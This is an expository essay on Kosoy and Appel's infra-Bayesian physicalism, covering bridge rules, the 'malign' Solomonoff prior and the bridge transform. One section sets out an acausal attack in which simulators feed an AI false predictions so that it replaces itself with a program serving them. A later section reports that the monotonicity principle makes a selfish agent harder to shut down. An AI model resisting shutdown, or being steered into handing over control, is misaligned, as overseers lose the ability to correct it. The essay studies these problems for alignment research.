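The laws of physics make no reference to an observer. An agent that knows a theory of quantum fields can't predict what its camera will record unless it also knows where the camera is and how its pixels respond to the fields. A Cartesian agent therefore has to add a bridge rule, which translates physical states into its observations and its actions into physical events. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), expect this rule to take more bits to write down than the laws of physics, though far fewer than a full description of the state of the universe.

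### Bridges between physics and experience

Earlier discussions of naturalized induction called these links phenomenological bridges. In one example, an agent lives in a grid of white, grey and black tiles and sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow patches. It can assume that each shade always produces the same colour, which requires complicated laws for how the tiles change, or it can assume a complicated link between shades and colours, which allows much simpler laws. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far, but they predict different future colours.

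There is no obvious limit to set on how complicated a bridge may be. If any bridge is allowed, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate link from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges are allowed, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own experiences. Fixing the bridge in advance is risky because designers are not certain how the hardware produces the agent's perceptions, and the hardware may change. The earlier discussions concluded that an agent needs bridge hypotheses it can revise. Kosoy and Appel want to do without bridge hypotheses. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent instead looks for places where the universe runs the agent's own program.

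Other researchers have modified AIXI, most directly by letting the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in an environment that returns each action as the next reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the agent might never pick such a sequence itself. Rescaling the agent's prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 does let it learn deterministic environments.

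Reflective AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter consider an excellent approach, gives both the agent and its environments access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments it considers, so one of those environments can contain the agent. But both modified agents still state their hypotheses in terms of actions and observations, so they need bridge rules.

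### Simplicity in the wrong vocabulary

Kosoy and Appel's first argument against bridge rules is that they lead a Cartesian agent's prior to give the true hypothesis little weight. The agent applies Occam's razor to descriptions of its own actions and observations instead of fields and particles. Described this way, the true hypothesis includes a bridge rule, so it is long even if the laws of physics are short.

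Before it has seen anything, the agent also considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, which it ought to know is wrong. The prior has this effect because a bridge from the dust takes about as many bits to specify as a bridge from the robot's camera. A Cartesian prior therefore does not do what its designers wanted from Occam's razor, but the harm depends on how quickly data correct the mistake.

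### A towel over the camera

Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black for the first time. One hypothesis is that physics stays the same. Another is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes once all the pixels go black. Both hypotheses fit the agent's past observations equally well, so they differ only in the length of their descriptions.

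"All pixels are black" is a short description in the agent's vocabulary. If the exception adds 20 bits, the hypothesis that includes it has about a millionth of the weight of the one that doesn't. In the vocabulary of physics, the description would have to pick out this particular camera among all the fields and particles in the universe. If that takes 10,000 bits, the relative weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Filan remarked in the AXRP interview that the new constant could be a simpler number than the real one, which would offset some of the added bits.

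An agent that gives the exception a weight of one in a million still expects normal physics. But many other exceptions are about as short, and one that predicts a large enough gain or loss can change a decision even if it is very unlikely. The agent also can't rule them all out in advance, because there will always be simple events it has not yet seen.

### Theories of one's own origin

People find a theory more credible if it explains why they exist. They then apply the theory to other questions, for example using evolution to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. According to Kosoy and Appel, a Cartesian agent can't reason like this because it takes its own existence for granted.

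Suppose one theory gives a probability of 1/10 that a universe will ever contain such an agent, and another gives 1/1,000. If the agent counts its existence as evidence, it should multiply the first theory's weight relative to the second by 100. A Cartesian hypothesis makes predictions only once the agent exists to act and observe. Every such hypothesis therefore gives the agent's existence a probability of 1, and the weights do not change.

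Kosoy went further in the interview, saying that events before the agent existed are not defined for it. This claim seems too strong. One of the programs in the Solomonoff prior simulates the universe from its beginning and outputs what the agent sees, so an agent that uses this prior can still learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria. It loses only the evidence that its own existence provides.

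### Simulators in another universe

The most alarming argument, that the Solomonoff prior is "malign", comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets it out in detail. Kosoy and Appel call the danger an acausal attack because the attackers have no causal contact with their target.

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves.
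2. The inhabitants discover that their universe has simple laws. They realize that programs that simulate it have considerable weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that an AI in another universe may be using that prior to make important decisions.
3. They simulate the AI's surroundings and write down what it is about to observe, in a place in their own universe that is easy to specify.
4. The program "simulate this universe and read that place" now predicts the AI's observations correctly. It is shorter than the true hypothesis if the simple universe and the reading rule together take fewer bits than the AI's own universe and its bridge rule.
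5. At a moment they choose, the inhabitants change the predictions. The AI now expects a catastrophe unless it replaces itself with a program that serves them.

Each bit by which a hypothesis is shorter doubles its weight, so if the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, the AI is about 10³⁰ times more confident in it. The prediction of catastrophe is false, but the AI finds this out only after it has replaced itself, if at all. If it complies, it never observes what would have happened had it refused.

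Appel (2021), in *Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI*, explains why a program containing a civilization, its computers and a simulation of somebody else's world could be the shorter one. The prior depends only on a program's length, and a short program can produce an enormous computation. The simulators work out the AI's bridge rule as part of that computation, so the rule adds nothing to the program's length. Their plan to deceive the AI adds nothing either, because nobody has to write it into the program.

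Xu guesses that a universe based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a few rules, would take about 16 bytes to specify, including a starting pattern and a reading rule. He puts the plausible range for such universes at 10 to 1,000 bytes. Singling out an important decision made with the Solomonoff prior would take at least a megabyte. These figures are very rough, and nobody has shown that a starting pattern of a few bytes leads to intelligent life.

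One objection is that there are far fewer short programs than long ones, so a few simple universes can't attack all the complicated ones. Appel accepts that this limits the attack, but thinks a universe running a powerful AI of this type would attract more than its share of attention. A commenter added that attackers could avoid having to pick one target by reading the incoming observations, working out which universe they come from, and responding accordingly.

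In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he long doubted the argument because he thought the prior was a sound standard of reasoning, so if it gave weight to simulators, people should too. He now sees how an attack might work. Solomonoff induction assigns low probability to being run on a computer, so evidence that it is inside a robot is improbable under its prior, and the simulator hypothesis offers an explanation. The simulators would be interested only in minds that make decisions, so their hypothesis needs few bits to rule out stars and dust.

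Wyeth still thinks the attack depends on many conditions. The attackers' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, and their target must be able to work out what they want. He also expects the target to learn gradually that nobody interferes at pivotal moments, though this may take many years. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

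The attack may not depend on the Solomonoff prior. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part that relies on this prior. Kosoy thinks any sufficiently powerful Cartesian agent that favours simple explanations is at risk. She also points out that the AI's users need not share its conclusion, even if they see the same evidence. Simulators have a reason to imitate a powerful AI's observations, but little reason to imitate an ordinary person's.

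### Does a fixed cost matter?

A defender of Cartesian agents can answer all this with a theorem. Suppose the true hypothesis is a program of length K that gives the data x a probability P(x). The Solomonoff prior gives that program a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the probability M(x) that the prior gives the data satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · P(x).

This holds for data of any length. If the true program predicts every bit with certainty, P(x) is 1 and M(x) can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the agent gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, M(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times in the agent's life. A bridge rule of 1,000 bits therefore adds at most 1,000 mistakes of this kind. With a million-pixel camera, the agent gets enough data to make and correct them almost at once. The theorem holds without any assumptions about dust, towels or simulators, because any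 hypothesis that predicts badly loses its weight. A commenter on Wyeth's essay noted that a similar bound holds for a computable version of the method, which considers only programs of limited length and running time.

Kosoy and Appel first reply that those bits may be a much greater burden for a practical agent, because it has to test more hypotheses. When the agent has to act as well as predict, learning time can also grow much faster than description length. They cite the password game, in which each extra bit doubles the learning time. The game proves that the theorem does not carry over to every agent that acts, but it is weak evidence about bridge rules, because a robot learns much more from a camera frame than from a wrong password.

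Their second point is stronger. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not the harm each one does. An agent that makes only one serious mistake does very well by this standard, even if that mistake is handing control to someone else.

The theorem also does not help the agent choose between hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far. Data quickly eliminate the vast majority of hypotheses, which predict badly, and leave a small group that predict well. The simulators' program stays in that group because it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the attack. If it started with 10³⁰ times the weight of the true hypothesis, it still has that advantage when the agent makes the critical decision.

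The agent could act only when all its remaining hypotheses agree that an action is safe, and otherwise ask for help. Delegative reinforcement learning does this, but to avoid discarding the true hypothesis here, its threshold η would have to be about 10⁻³⁰. The bound on how many times the agent asks for help grows with 1/η, so it would be too large to be useful.

The reply refutes the claim that a fixed penalty is always harmless, but only if some rival hypothesis has a shorter description than the true one and matches its predictions. If no such rival exists, the theorem mostly answers the worry about dust, and the agent learns its bridge rule from ordinary data. The towel is an intermediate case, because the strange hypothesis matches the true one's predictions until the pixels go black but has a longer description, so it matters only when the stakes are very high. The case against bridge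 rules therefore depends mostly on whether the acausal attack is realistic.

Kosoy also allows that a Cartesian agent might come to reason without bridge rules by itself, but it would need a hypothesis that refers to its own source code. AIXI has no finite source code, but an agent with access to a computer might be able to run a short version of itself. This would reduce the harm, though she still sees advantages in building the agent to reason without bridge rules from the start. Kosoy and Appel expected such agents to learn faster but had not yet proved better regret bounds for them.

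### When the observer can be copied

Kosoy has also studied environments that can copy the agent, a setting she calls anthropic reinforcement learning. The agent can then have trouble forming a correct hypothesis about its own observations, even when the physics is simple and fully known.

In a coin version of one of her examples, each robot in a large population tosses its own fair coin and then presses one of two buttons. Button A copies the robot if it got heads, and button B copies it if it got tails. Each copy keeps all the original's memories. Out of 100 robots, about 50 get heads. If they all press A, 100 robots will remember heads and 50 will remember tails, so a robot picked at random remembers heads with probability 2/3. If they all press B, the probability is 1/3. Over many rounds, the average robot remembers heads in about two-thirds of its tosses if the robots always press A,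 and in about one-third if they always press B.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives each observation a probability that depends only on what came before. The correct probability of heads for the average robot depends on which button the robots press afterwards, so no single hypothesis of this kind is right for both policies. A probability distribution can still describe the whole population at every step, but a robot can't turn it into one forecast of its own observations that holds whatever the robots do.

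Copying can cause problems even when the robots have no choices to make. Suppose every robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and every robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. After two steps, a robot that starts in state 0 has two successors, with the histories 0-1-0 and 0-1-1, so half of the robots remember 0-1-0. One step later, the first robot has one successor and the second has two, so only a third of the robots remember starting with 0-1-0. No single distribution over histories gives both figures. The share settles at about 38 per cent, so one hypothesis can be nearly right for late populations in this case. Kosoy found that this no longer works in general once the robots' actions affect who gets copied.

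The observations depend on what the agent does later, so the problem resembles Newcomb's, and Kosoy proposes a similar solution. Murphy picks a moment, guesses the robots' policy up to then, and draws one history at random from the population that this policy would produce. The robot sees the observations in that history, and if it ever acts differently from the guess, it goes to Nirvana. This gives a law that agrees with what the average robot sees at any given moment. If the robots can learn the law, their average utility at late times should be close to the best that the law guarantees. Kosoy expected this guarantee to equal the best average that any policy could achieve, but had not checked.

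She also thought the result would hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies, so the theory would not have to settle how to count minds. In the AXRP interview, she doubted that there is a correct way to count them. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do side by side. The count is much less clear for one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, it matters only whether the universe runs the agent with a given history, not how many copies with that history there are.

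## How infra-Bayesian physicalism models the world

An agent without bridge rules needs another way to connect a description of the universe with what it sees. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent works out which inputs its own program would run on in the universe a hypothesis describes. If that universe runs the program on the input "red room", the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This requires an exact account of what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Appel gave one in 2021 and used it to define the agent's choices and values.

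### Beliefs about programs and physics

Given a finite list of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet, γ assigns one output to every program, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. For three programs that output 0 or 1, Γ has eight elements. Only one assignment in Γ is correct, because each program has only one true output, but the agent may not know which assignment it is. Γ also includes impossible assignments, such as one where a program that tests for prime numbers outputs "prime" for 91, which is 7 × 13.

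Some programs never halt and so have no output, but each γ assigns them one anyway. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this is harmless because no observation can contradict the made-up output.

The other ingredient is Φ, the set of physical states. A state φ is an entire history of the universe. Γ is the same for every hypothesis, but each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis may describe the world as particles, another as fields, and a third as cells on a grid.

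A physicalist hypothesis is an imprecise belief Ξ about pairs (γ, φ). Ξ differs slightly from a credal set. It is a closed convex set of contributions, which assign pairs non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. At least one contribution in Ξ has weights that add up to exactly 1. If a contribution is in Ξ, so is every contribution that gives each pair the same weight or less. Kosoy and Appel also replace utility with loss, so the agent minimizes its highest expected loss over Ξ. If losses are never negative, adding these smaller contributions to a credal set does not change the highest expected loss.

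The useful part of a hypothesis is how it connects programs to physics. Suppose somebody runs a program on a laptop to display a number on the screen. The agent may not know the program's output or what the screen will show, but it can believe that the two will match. Designers don't have to specify these connections by hand, because the prior covers hypotheses with many different connections and the agent's evidence determines which of them matter for its decisions.

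### The bridge transform

Informally, Kosoy counts the universe as running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Kosoy and Appel make this precise with α, the subset of Γ containing the assignments that the physical state leaves open. The universe runs a program exactly when every assignment in α gives that program the same output, meaning that the physical state determines the output.

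A subset can record more than a list of running programs can. Suppose there are two programs and α contains only the assignments (0, 0) and (1, 1). The physical state then shows that the two outputs are equal but not what they are. Kosoy and Appel call such programs entangled.

The bridge transform turns the belief Ξ about pairs (γ, φ) into a belief Br(Ξ) about triples (γ, α, φ). The 2021 version is now called the liberal bridge transform, to distinguish it from a revision made in 2025. A contribution ω on triples belongs to Br(Ξ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

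1. ω gives weight only to triples in which γ is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution ωₛ is in Ξ, where

ωₛ(γ′, φ) = Σ ω(γ, α, φ), summed over all γ and α such that s(γ) = γ′ and γ′ is in α.

The first condition requires the true outputs to be among those that the physical state leaves open. The second uses a function s to replace the outputs with others while keeping the physical state the same. If α rules out the new outputs, the definition discards the weight on that combination. If α leaves them open, the original belief must allow the new combination of outputs and physical state. So α can leave outputs open only if the agent's belief allows each of them to be true in the same physical state.

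### One program and a lamp

An invented example with a single program shows how the conditions work. The program outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1}. The two physical states are a, where a lamp is off, and b, where it is on.

Suppose first that the lamp displays the output. The belief Ξ contains every contribution that gives weight only to (0, a) and (1, b). The output cannot be 0 with the lamp off and α = {0, 1}, because the function that changes every output to 1 turns this triple into the pair (1, a), which Ξ does not allow. The same reasoning excludes α = {0, 1} when the lamp is on. That leaves α = {0} with the lamp off and α = {1} with the lamp on. Both settle the output, so the universe runs the program.

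Now suppose the lamp stays off whatever the program outputs, and Ξ contains every contribution that gives weight only to (0, a) and (1, a). With α = {0, 1}, each substitution leads to one of these two allowed pairs, so the universe need not run the program. It might still run it, because α = {0} also passes the test. Changing the output to 1 takes it outside α, so the definition discards the weight, and a contribution with no weight is always in Ξ.

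Finally, suppose the agent is already certain that the output is 0 but knows nothing about the lamp. Ξ now allows only (0, a) and (0, b). If α were {0, 1}, changing the output to 1 would give (1, a) or (1, b), and Ξ allows neither. The transform therefore excludes α = {0, 1}, so the program counts as running no matter what the lamp does. In the comments on the article, Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2, which the universe always counts as running.

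This last case shows why the theory needs imprecise beliefs. The agent can ask whether the universe runs a program only if it has Knightian uncertainty about the output, not just ordinary probabilities. Suppose the lamp is always off and the agent gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2. Ξ then allows a weight of at most 1/2 on each of (0, a) and (1, a).

Let u be the weight that a member of Br(Ξ) gives to α = {0, 1}. Changing every output to 1 moves u to (1, a), in addition to any weight on α = {1}, so these two weights together can't exceed 1/2. The same holds for output 0 and the weight on α = {0}. Adding the two limits shows that the member's total weight plus u is at most 1. So a member with total weight 1 must have u = 0, which means the program is running, even though the lamp reveals nothing about it. Kosoy says that for Bayesian hypotheses the transform degenerates, so that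 "more or less, all programs are always running".

The example also raises a doubt about whether the theory is as objective as intended, since whether a program counts as running can depend on what the agent already knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is a physical object, so once it has learned a fact, the universe contains a record of that fact. A second agent that knows the first is rational should then agree that the fact is settled in that universe. They offer this as a possibility and would like theorems about when two such agents must agree. The reply works best for universes that contain the agent. A universe without the agent need not contain any record of what the agent knows, but the transform still counts the program as running there.

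### Partial evidence and finer detail

Most physical evidence about a program is less clear than a lamp that displays its output. Let P₀ be the distribution over physical states if the output is 0, and P₁ the distribution if it is 1, and suppose the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. Kosoy and Appel prove that the greatest weight any member of Br(Ξ) gives to the program not running is

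1 − d(P₀, P₁),

where d is the total variation distance, half the sum of |P₀(φ) − P₁(φ)| over all states.

Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The distance between the two distributions is 0.7, so the weight on the program not running is at most 0.3. It is as if the lamp displayed the output 70 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved independently of it. The limit is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no state in common, in which case the program certainly runs.

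The transform sets no such upper limit on the program running. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent can always replace its description of the world with a more detailed one, such as one in terms of atoms rather than everyday objects, and that the finer description may reveal programs the coarser one missed. The agent can never know that it has reached the finest level, so it can be sure that some programs are running but never that a program is not. This leads to the monotonicity principle, which forbids an agent to prefer that a computation not be run. The 2025 revision removes this principle.

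### How the agent finds itself

The agent is itself a program, G. It takes a history h of actions and observations and outputs the next action, G(h). So the list of programs includes one that computes G(h) for each possible history h.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares what would happen if G, given the red room as input, raised its left hand with what would happen if G raised its right hand. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs G on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. The agent has to know its own source code to do this, which is a mild requirement because quining, a standard technique in computer science, lets programs refer to their own code.

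This replaces the bridge rule, because the physics and the agent's own code, G, determine where the code runs and on which inputs. A physicalist agent knows from the start that it is one of the things in the universe that run G.

The agent compares whole policies in advance instead of updating its hypotheses as it makes observations. Its observations still matter because a policy can prescribe different actions after different histories. A hypothesis under which the universe never runs G has almost no influence on the comparison, because the loss under it is about the same for every policy.

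Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 1/2. Under the first, the universe runs G, and two policies have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. Under the second, the universe never runs G, and both policies have a loss of 1. The overall losses are 0.6 and 0.8, and the difference comes entirely from the hypothesis under which the agent exists.

The same mechanism lets the agent use theories of its own origin. In the earlier example, two theories put the probability that the agent exists at 1/10 and 1/1,000. If the stakes are similar, the choice of policy affects expected loss about 100 times as much under the first theory. Hypotheses under which the universe runs G on nearly every input also have little influence, because almost everything happens whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel note that this fails for some losses, such as those that depend on actions but not observations, but they consider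 these contrived.

### What would happen under another policy

To compare policies, the agent needs to know what would happen if it followed each one. It first applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and averages the results using its prior. Averaging before the transform could erase evidence that the universe runs a program. Suppose the lamp displays the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. The universe runs the program in both cases, but if the agent averaged the two beliefs first, the lamp would be on half the time for either output.

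For each policy π, the agent then keeps only the members that give all their weight to pairs (γ, α) consistent with π. The loss of the policy is

loss(π) = max Σ ω(γ, α) · L(γ, α),

where the sum is over all pairs, the maximum is over the members ω that remain, and L is the loss the agent assigns to each pair. It chooses the policy with the lowest result.

This step also requires Knightian uncertainty, here about the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the agent gave a probability of 0.9 to raising its left hand and 0.1 to raising its right. If it considered a policy of raising its right hand, the remaining members would have a total weight of at most 0.1, so the expected loss could be at most a tenth of the maximum. Less likely actions would therefore look better, and an action the agent was certain not to take would have no loss at all, which is the Nirvana of the earlier theory.

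The simplest definition of "consistent with π" requires that, according to γ, G do what π prescribes after every possible history. Updateless decision theory would suggest this definition, but Kosoy and Appel reject it because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with false memories. Somebody might run G on a history that never took place. If the agent had to take such cases into account, it could not rely on its memories and so could not learn from them.

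They therefore apply the requirement only to histories that meet two conditions:

- For each earlier action in the history, every assignment in α agrees that G outputs this action at that point.
- The history can continue to the end of the agent's life in a way that is consistent with γ.

Suppose the agent remembers seeing a green room, raising its left hand, and then seeing a red room. The first condition holds only if the universe ran G on the green room and G raised its left hand. The second condition concerns a computer that the agent can use to run other programs. If the history contains a wrong answer from that computer, the agent is not responsible for what it does next.

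Filan asked whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the chain of memories. Kosoy answered that neither would, because the continuity is logical rather than physical. If the sequence of actions and observations resumes where it stopped, the gap makes no difference.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. Their only result in its favour is that whether a pair (γ, α) counts as consistent with a policy depends only on what the policy does after histories that could arise if the agent followed it. A theorem showing that agents using this definition learn well would support it much better.

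### Values that refer to computations

An agent's loss can't refer directly to physical states, because each hypothesis describes them differently. If an agent that wants paperclips learns that the world consists of quantum fields, its values refer to objects that its best physical theory doesn't mention. This problem is known as an ontological crisis. Adding a rule to each hypothesis that translates its states into paperclips would bring back the difficulties with bridge rules, since this is another bridge rule. For example, a hypothesis in which the fine-structure constant doubles once all paperclips are red would be only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because the rule would already define paperclips.

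Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss L(γ, α) on the outputs of programs and on which of those outputs the physical state determines. The loss has this same domain under every hypothesis, and it lets the agent care about things it will never observe. If a person's mind is a computation, the agent can care about what happens in that computation wherever the universe runs it.

For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, the relevant program is G. The agent starts with an ordinary loss for each complete life. Given α, it takes every history the universe actually runs it through and assigns each one the loss of its worst possible continuation. The overall loss is the lowest of these. Suppose one copy of the agent stops running after a day, and its possible continuations have losses of 2 and 5, so its loss is 5. If another copy lives a full life with a loss of 3, the overall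 loss is 3. Kosoy and Appel describe this formula as somewhat arbitrary.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Their most concrete example of an unselfish loss uses the Game of Life. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves across the game's grid. Suppose an agent wants a glider at step 100. It assigns a loss of 0 to every complete history of the grid with a glider at that step, and 1 to every other history. The agent's own universe may have entirely different physics.

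The relevant programs calculate how the grid develops. For each number of steps t, a program takes the states of all the cells that can affect a given cell within t steps and outputs that cell's state after t steps. The input is a block of 9 cells for one step and 25 cells for two.

The agent looks for pieces of grid history that the universe has computed. A piece consists of a finite set of cells at particular steps, together with their states, and it counts if it meets two conditions:

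- If it contains a cell at some step, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it. A piece with one cell at step 2 must include 9 cells at step 1 and 25 at step 0.
- Every assignment in α agrees that the programs, when applied to the earlier states in the piece, output its later states.

The loss is then

L(α) = min over pieces (max over complete histories that contain the piece of the history's loss).

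The rules of the grid are fixed, so only the starting pattern can vary. If the universe has computed a piece with a glider at step 100, every complete history that contains this piece has the glider too, so the loss is 0. Otherwise, the rest of the grid can always be filled in without a glider at that step, so the loss is 1. The agent could therefore bring the loss to 0 by using any computer to run a simulation with a glider at step 100.

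An agent that wanted diamonds could use the same method. Its designers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond", and the agent would care about computations that follow this theory and produce diamonds. Kosoy and Appel point out that no choice of theory is uniquely right, because a definition of diamond based on chemistry may agree with one based on quantum mechanics in our universe but differ from it in others. Their construction allows a theory that leaves some events open, but they did not know how to handle one in which events are random. They think human values may have a similar form, since most of what people value concerns people and their relationships, and the brain may contain an implicit theory of both.

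One drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a thing from a sufficiently detailed simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum universe in which a computer simulates a classical one, and a classical universe in which a computer simulates a quantum one. Kosoy confirmed that the agent's loss would be about the same in both, because it depends on which computations run and not on what they run on. She suggested that some people may find this objectionable and others liberating, because they no longer have to ask whether they live in a simulation. The theory also can't express a preference for real diamonds over simulated ones.

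### What the 2021 article proves

Most of the theorems show that the bridge transform behaves sensibly. It exists for every belief Ξ, and dropping α from the result gives back Ξ. Making the agent's belief more precise never makes the transformed belief less precise. Adding physical detail unrelated to the programs doesn't change which of them run. If some programs' outputs follow from those of others, the agent can leave those programs out and derive their outputs afterwards. Kosoy and Appel say these properties are their main reason for adopting the definition, more than any intuition about what running a program means.

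Another theorem shows that if the agent treats α as the physical state and applies the transform again, it learns nothing new about which programs run. A commenter asked why the theory needs Φ if the loss depends only on γ and α. Kosoy answered that Φ matters for the prior, because the agent should prefer simple physical hypotheses. On reflection, she thought the theory might not need Φ if a simplicity prior were put directly on beliefs about γ and α that the transform leaves unchanged.

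The most substantial theorems show that the theory includes ordinary Cartesian agents as a special case. Kosoy and Appel take a law in which the environment responds only to actions the agent has taken, and translate it into a physicalist hypothesis. In this hypothesis, each γ is a policy and each physical state is a complete sequence of actions and observations. They prove that every policy has the same loss as in the Cartesian theory. The result still holds if the agent has a computer, provided the programs it runs there are independent of its own behaviour. The two theories differ if the agent simulates itself, because it should then expect to experience the simulation.

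They also differ in problems like Newcomb's. If Omega makes its prediction by running G, a selfish physicalist agent counts this run among its experiences, so its loss can depend on something that happens only in Omega's simulation. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that agents with unselfish losses should be able to avoid, but had not shown how.

The translation uses the agent's source code, which is long for an intelligent agent, so a physicalist agent gives little prior weight to a world with a sharp boundary around itself. It would need a lot of data to learn that it lived in such a world, just as an intelligent Cartesian agent would need a lot to learn physicalism.

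The article contains no regret bounds, though Kosoy told Filan that she expected simple ones could be proved. Under such a bound, an agent that can learn which universe it is in from an experiment, while losing almost no utility, should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run without losing utility.

Other parts of the theory are also unfinished. The definitions cover only finitely many programs and physical states and a fixed number of steps. Kosoy and Appel recommend a simplicity prior but do not define one. Kosoy suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior by giving its programs access to an oracle whose answers are a source of Knightian uncertainty. Nobody had worked out how much computation the bridge transform requires. There is also no obvious physicalist version of AIXI, because the agent must be a program that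 a universe could run and AIXI isn't computable. The article left open how to describe a quantum universe, which has no ordinary distribution over states. In a review about a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on the open problems because she had mostly been working on regret bounds for bandits. She also reported finding no new problems with the framework.

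## Disputes over physicalist hypotheses and values

The liberal bridge transform can show that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. When the agent also judges its choices by their worst case, this asymmetry limits which preferences it can have.

If a contribution in the transformed belief Br(Ξ) gives some weight to (γ, α, φ), then replacing α with a smaller set that still contains γ, while keeping γ and φ the same, produces another contribution in Br(Ξ). Fewer substituted outputs now fall within α, so the definition discards more weight than before, and the original belief already allowed the rest. A smaller α means that the physical state determines more outputs, so the universe runs more programs. The belief therefore always allows for more computation, up to α = {γ}, where every program on the list runs.

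Murphy picks the contribution with the highest expected loss, so he shrinks α whenever that makes things worse for the agent. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent with loss L judges its options exactly as if its loss were

L*(γ, α) = max L(γ, α′), over all sets α′ that lie within α and contain γ.

Shrinking α can't raise L*, a property called the monotonicity principle. Whatever loss the designers write, the agent will act as if running an extra computation never does harm.

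In an invented example, an agent decides whether to switch on a computer that runs a painful computation and displays its output. The loss is 1 if the universe runs this computation and 0 if it doesn't. If the computer is on, the display settles the output and the loss is 1. If the computer is off, the belief allows both an α that leaves the output open, with a loss of 0, and an α that settles it, with a loss of 1. Murphy picks the second, so the loss is again 1 and the agent has no reason to leave the computer off.

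A tiny benefit is then enough to make the agent switch the computer on. Suppose the same computer would also run the experience of a child enjoying an ice cream, and the agent incurs an extra loss of 0.01 if the universe doesn't run that experience. The worst-case loss is 1.01 if the computer stays off and 1 if the agent switches it on.

In the comments on the 2021 article, Kosoy explained that under this principle the destruction of the whole universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never make things worse. The article notes that this makes such an agent harder to shut down. The agent can still prefer one computation to another. For example, if it can add only one more life, it may choose a happy one over a miserable one.

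### Replies to the objection

People can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. In her review of the article, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

Kosoy and Appel had suggested four responses in the article. They thought it most plausible that the principle applies to perfect physicalists and that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the mathematics might be wrong. A simple repair would be to keep only the maximal members of the transformed belief, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. A third possibility was that people never fully believe in death. An agent has never died before, so it always gives some weight to an afterlife, and death then looks better than the worst case. Their last suggestion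 was to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

The argument about afterlives could explain why someone might prefer death to torture. Kosoy and Appel thought that similar reasoning would cover unselfish agents, but it is hard to see how doubts about death could explain the wish that a stranger's suffering had never begun. A reader of Kosoy's review tentatively suggested that evolution gave people an intense aversion to some kinds of suffering because it usually helped them survive. On this account, a preference for not existing is a side effect that people might abandon on reflection. Even if the preference arose this way, that wouldn't show that it is mistaken.

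Kosoy and Appel also argued that the principle might do little harm in practice. They expected an AI that learns a user's loss and applies the monotonic version of it to choose badly in two kinds of situation. The first is a choice between destroying everything and a worse future, which should arise only if something has already gone terribly wrong. The second is the creation of several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad. They saw little incentive for this unless the AI serves several users and gives each a separate world, in which case one user's world might contain atrocities against a copy of another. Another defence is that suffering takes up resources the AI could have used for something good. This doesn't help when the suffering is a by-product of something the AI values, as in the ice cream example.

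In April 2023, a critic argued that the problem goes beyond physicalism. He assumed that torturing many identical copies of a person is not proportionally worse than torturing one, since a simulation of torture hardly seems twice as bad if the computer checks every step twice. But an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it has not observed, so it may suppose that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible torture. If harm grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, one more adds only about 0.0000005 times the harm of the first. Assuming the worst gives the agent no reason to suppose that quarks also contain ice cream, so a new ice cream keeps its full value.

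Kosoy answered that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes that assumption because it gives the theory good mathematical properties when the agent refines its description of the world. She conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knew whether they were necessary. The critic's argument therefore applies only to an infra-Bayesian agent whose laws place no limits on what quarks contain.

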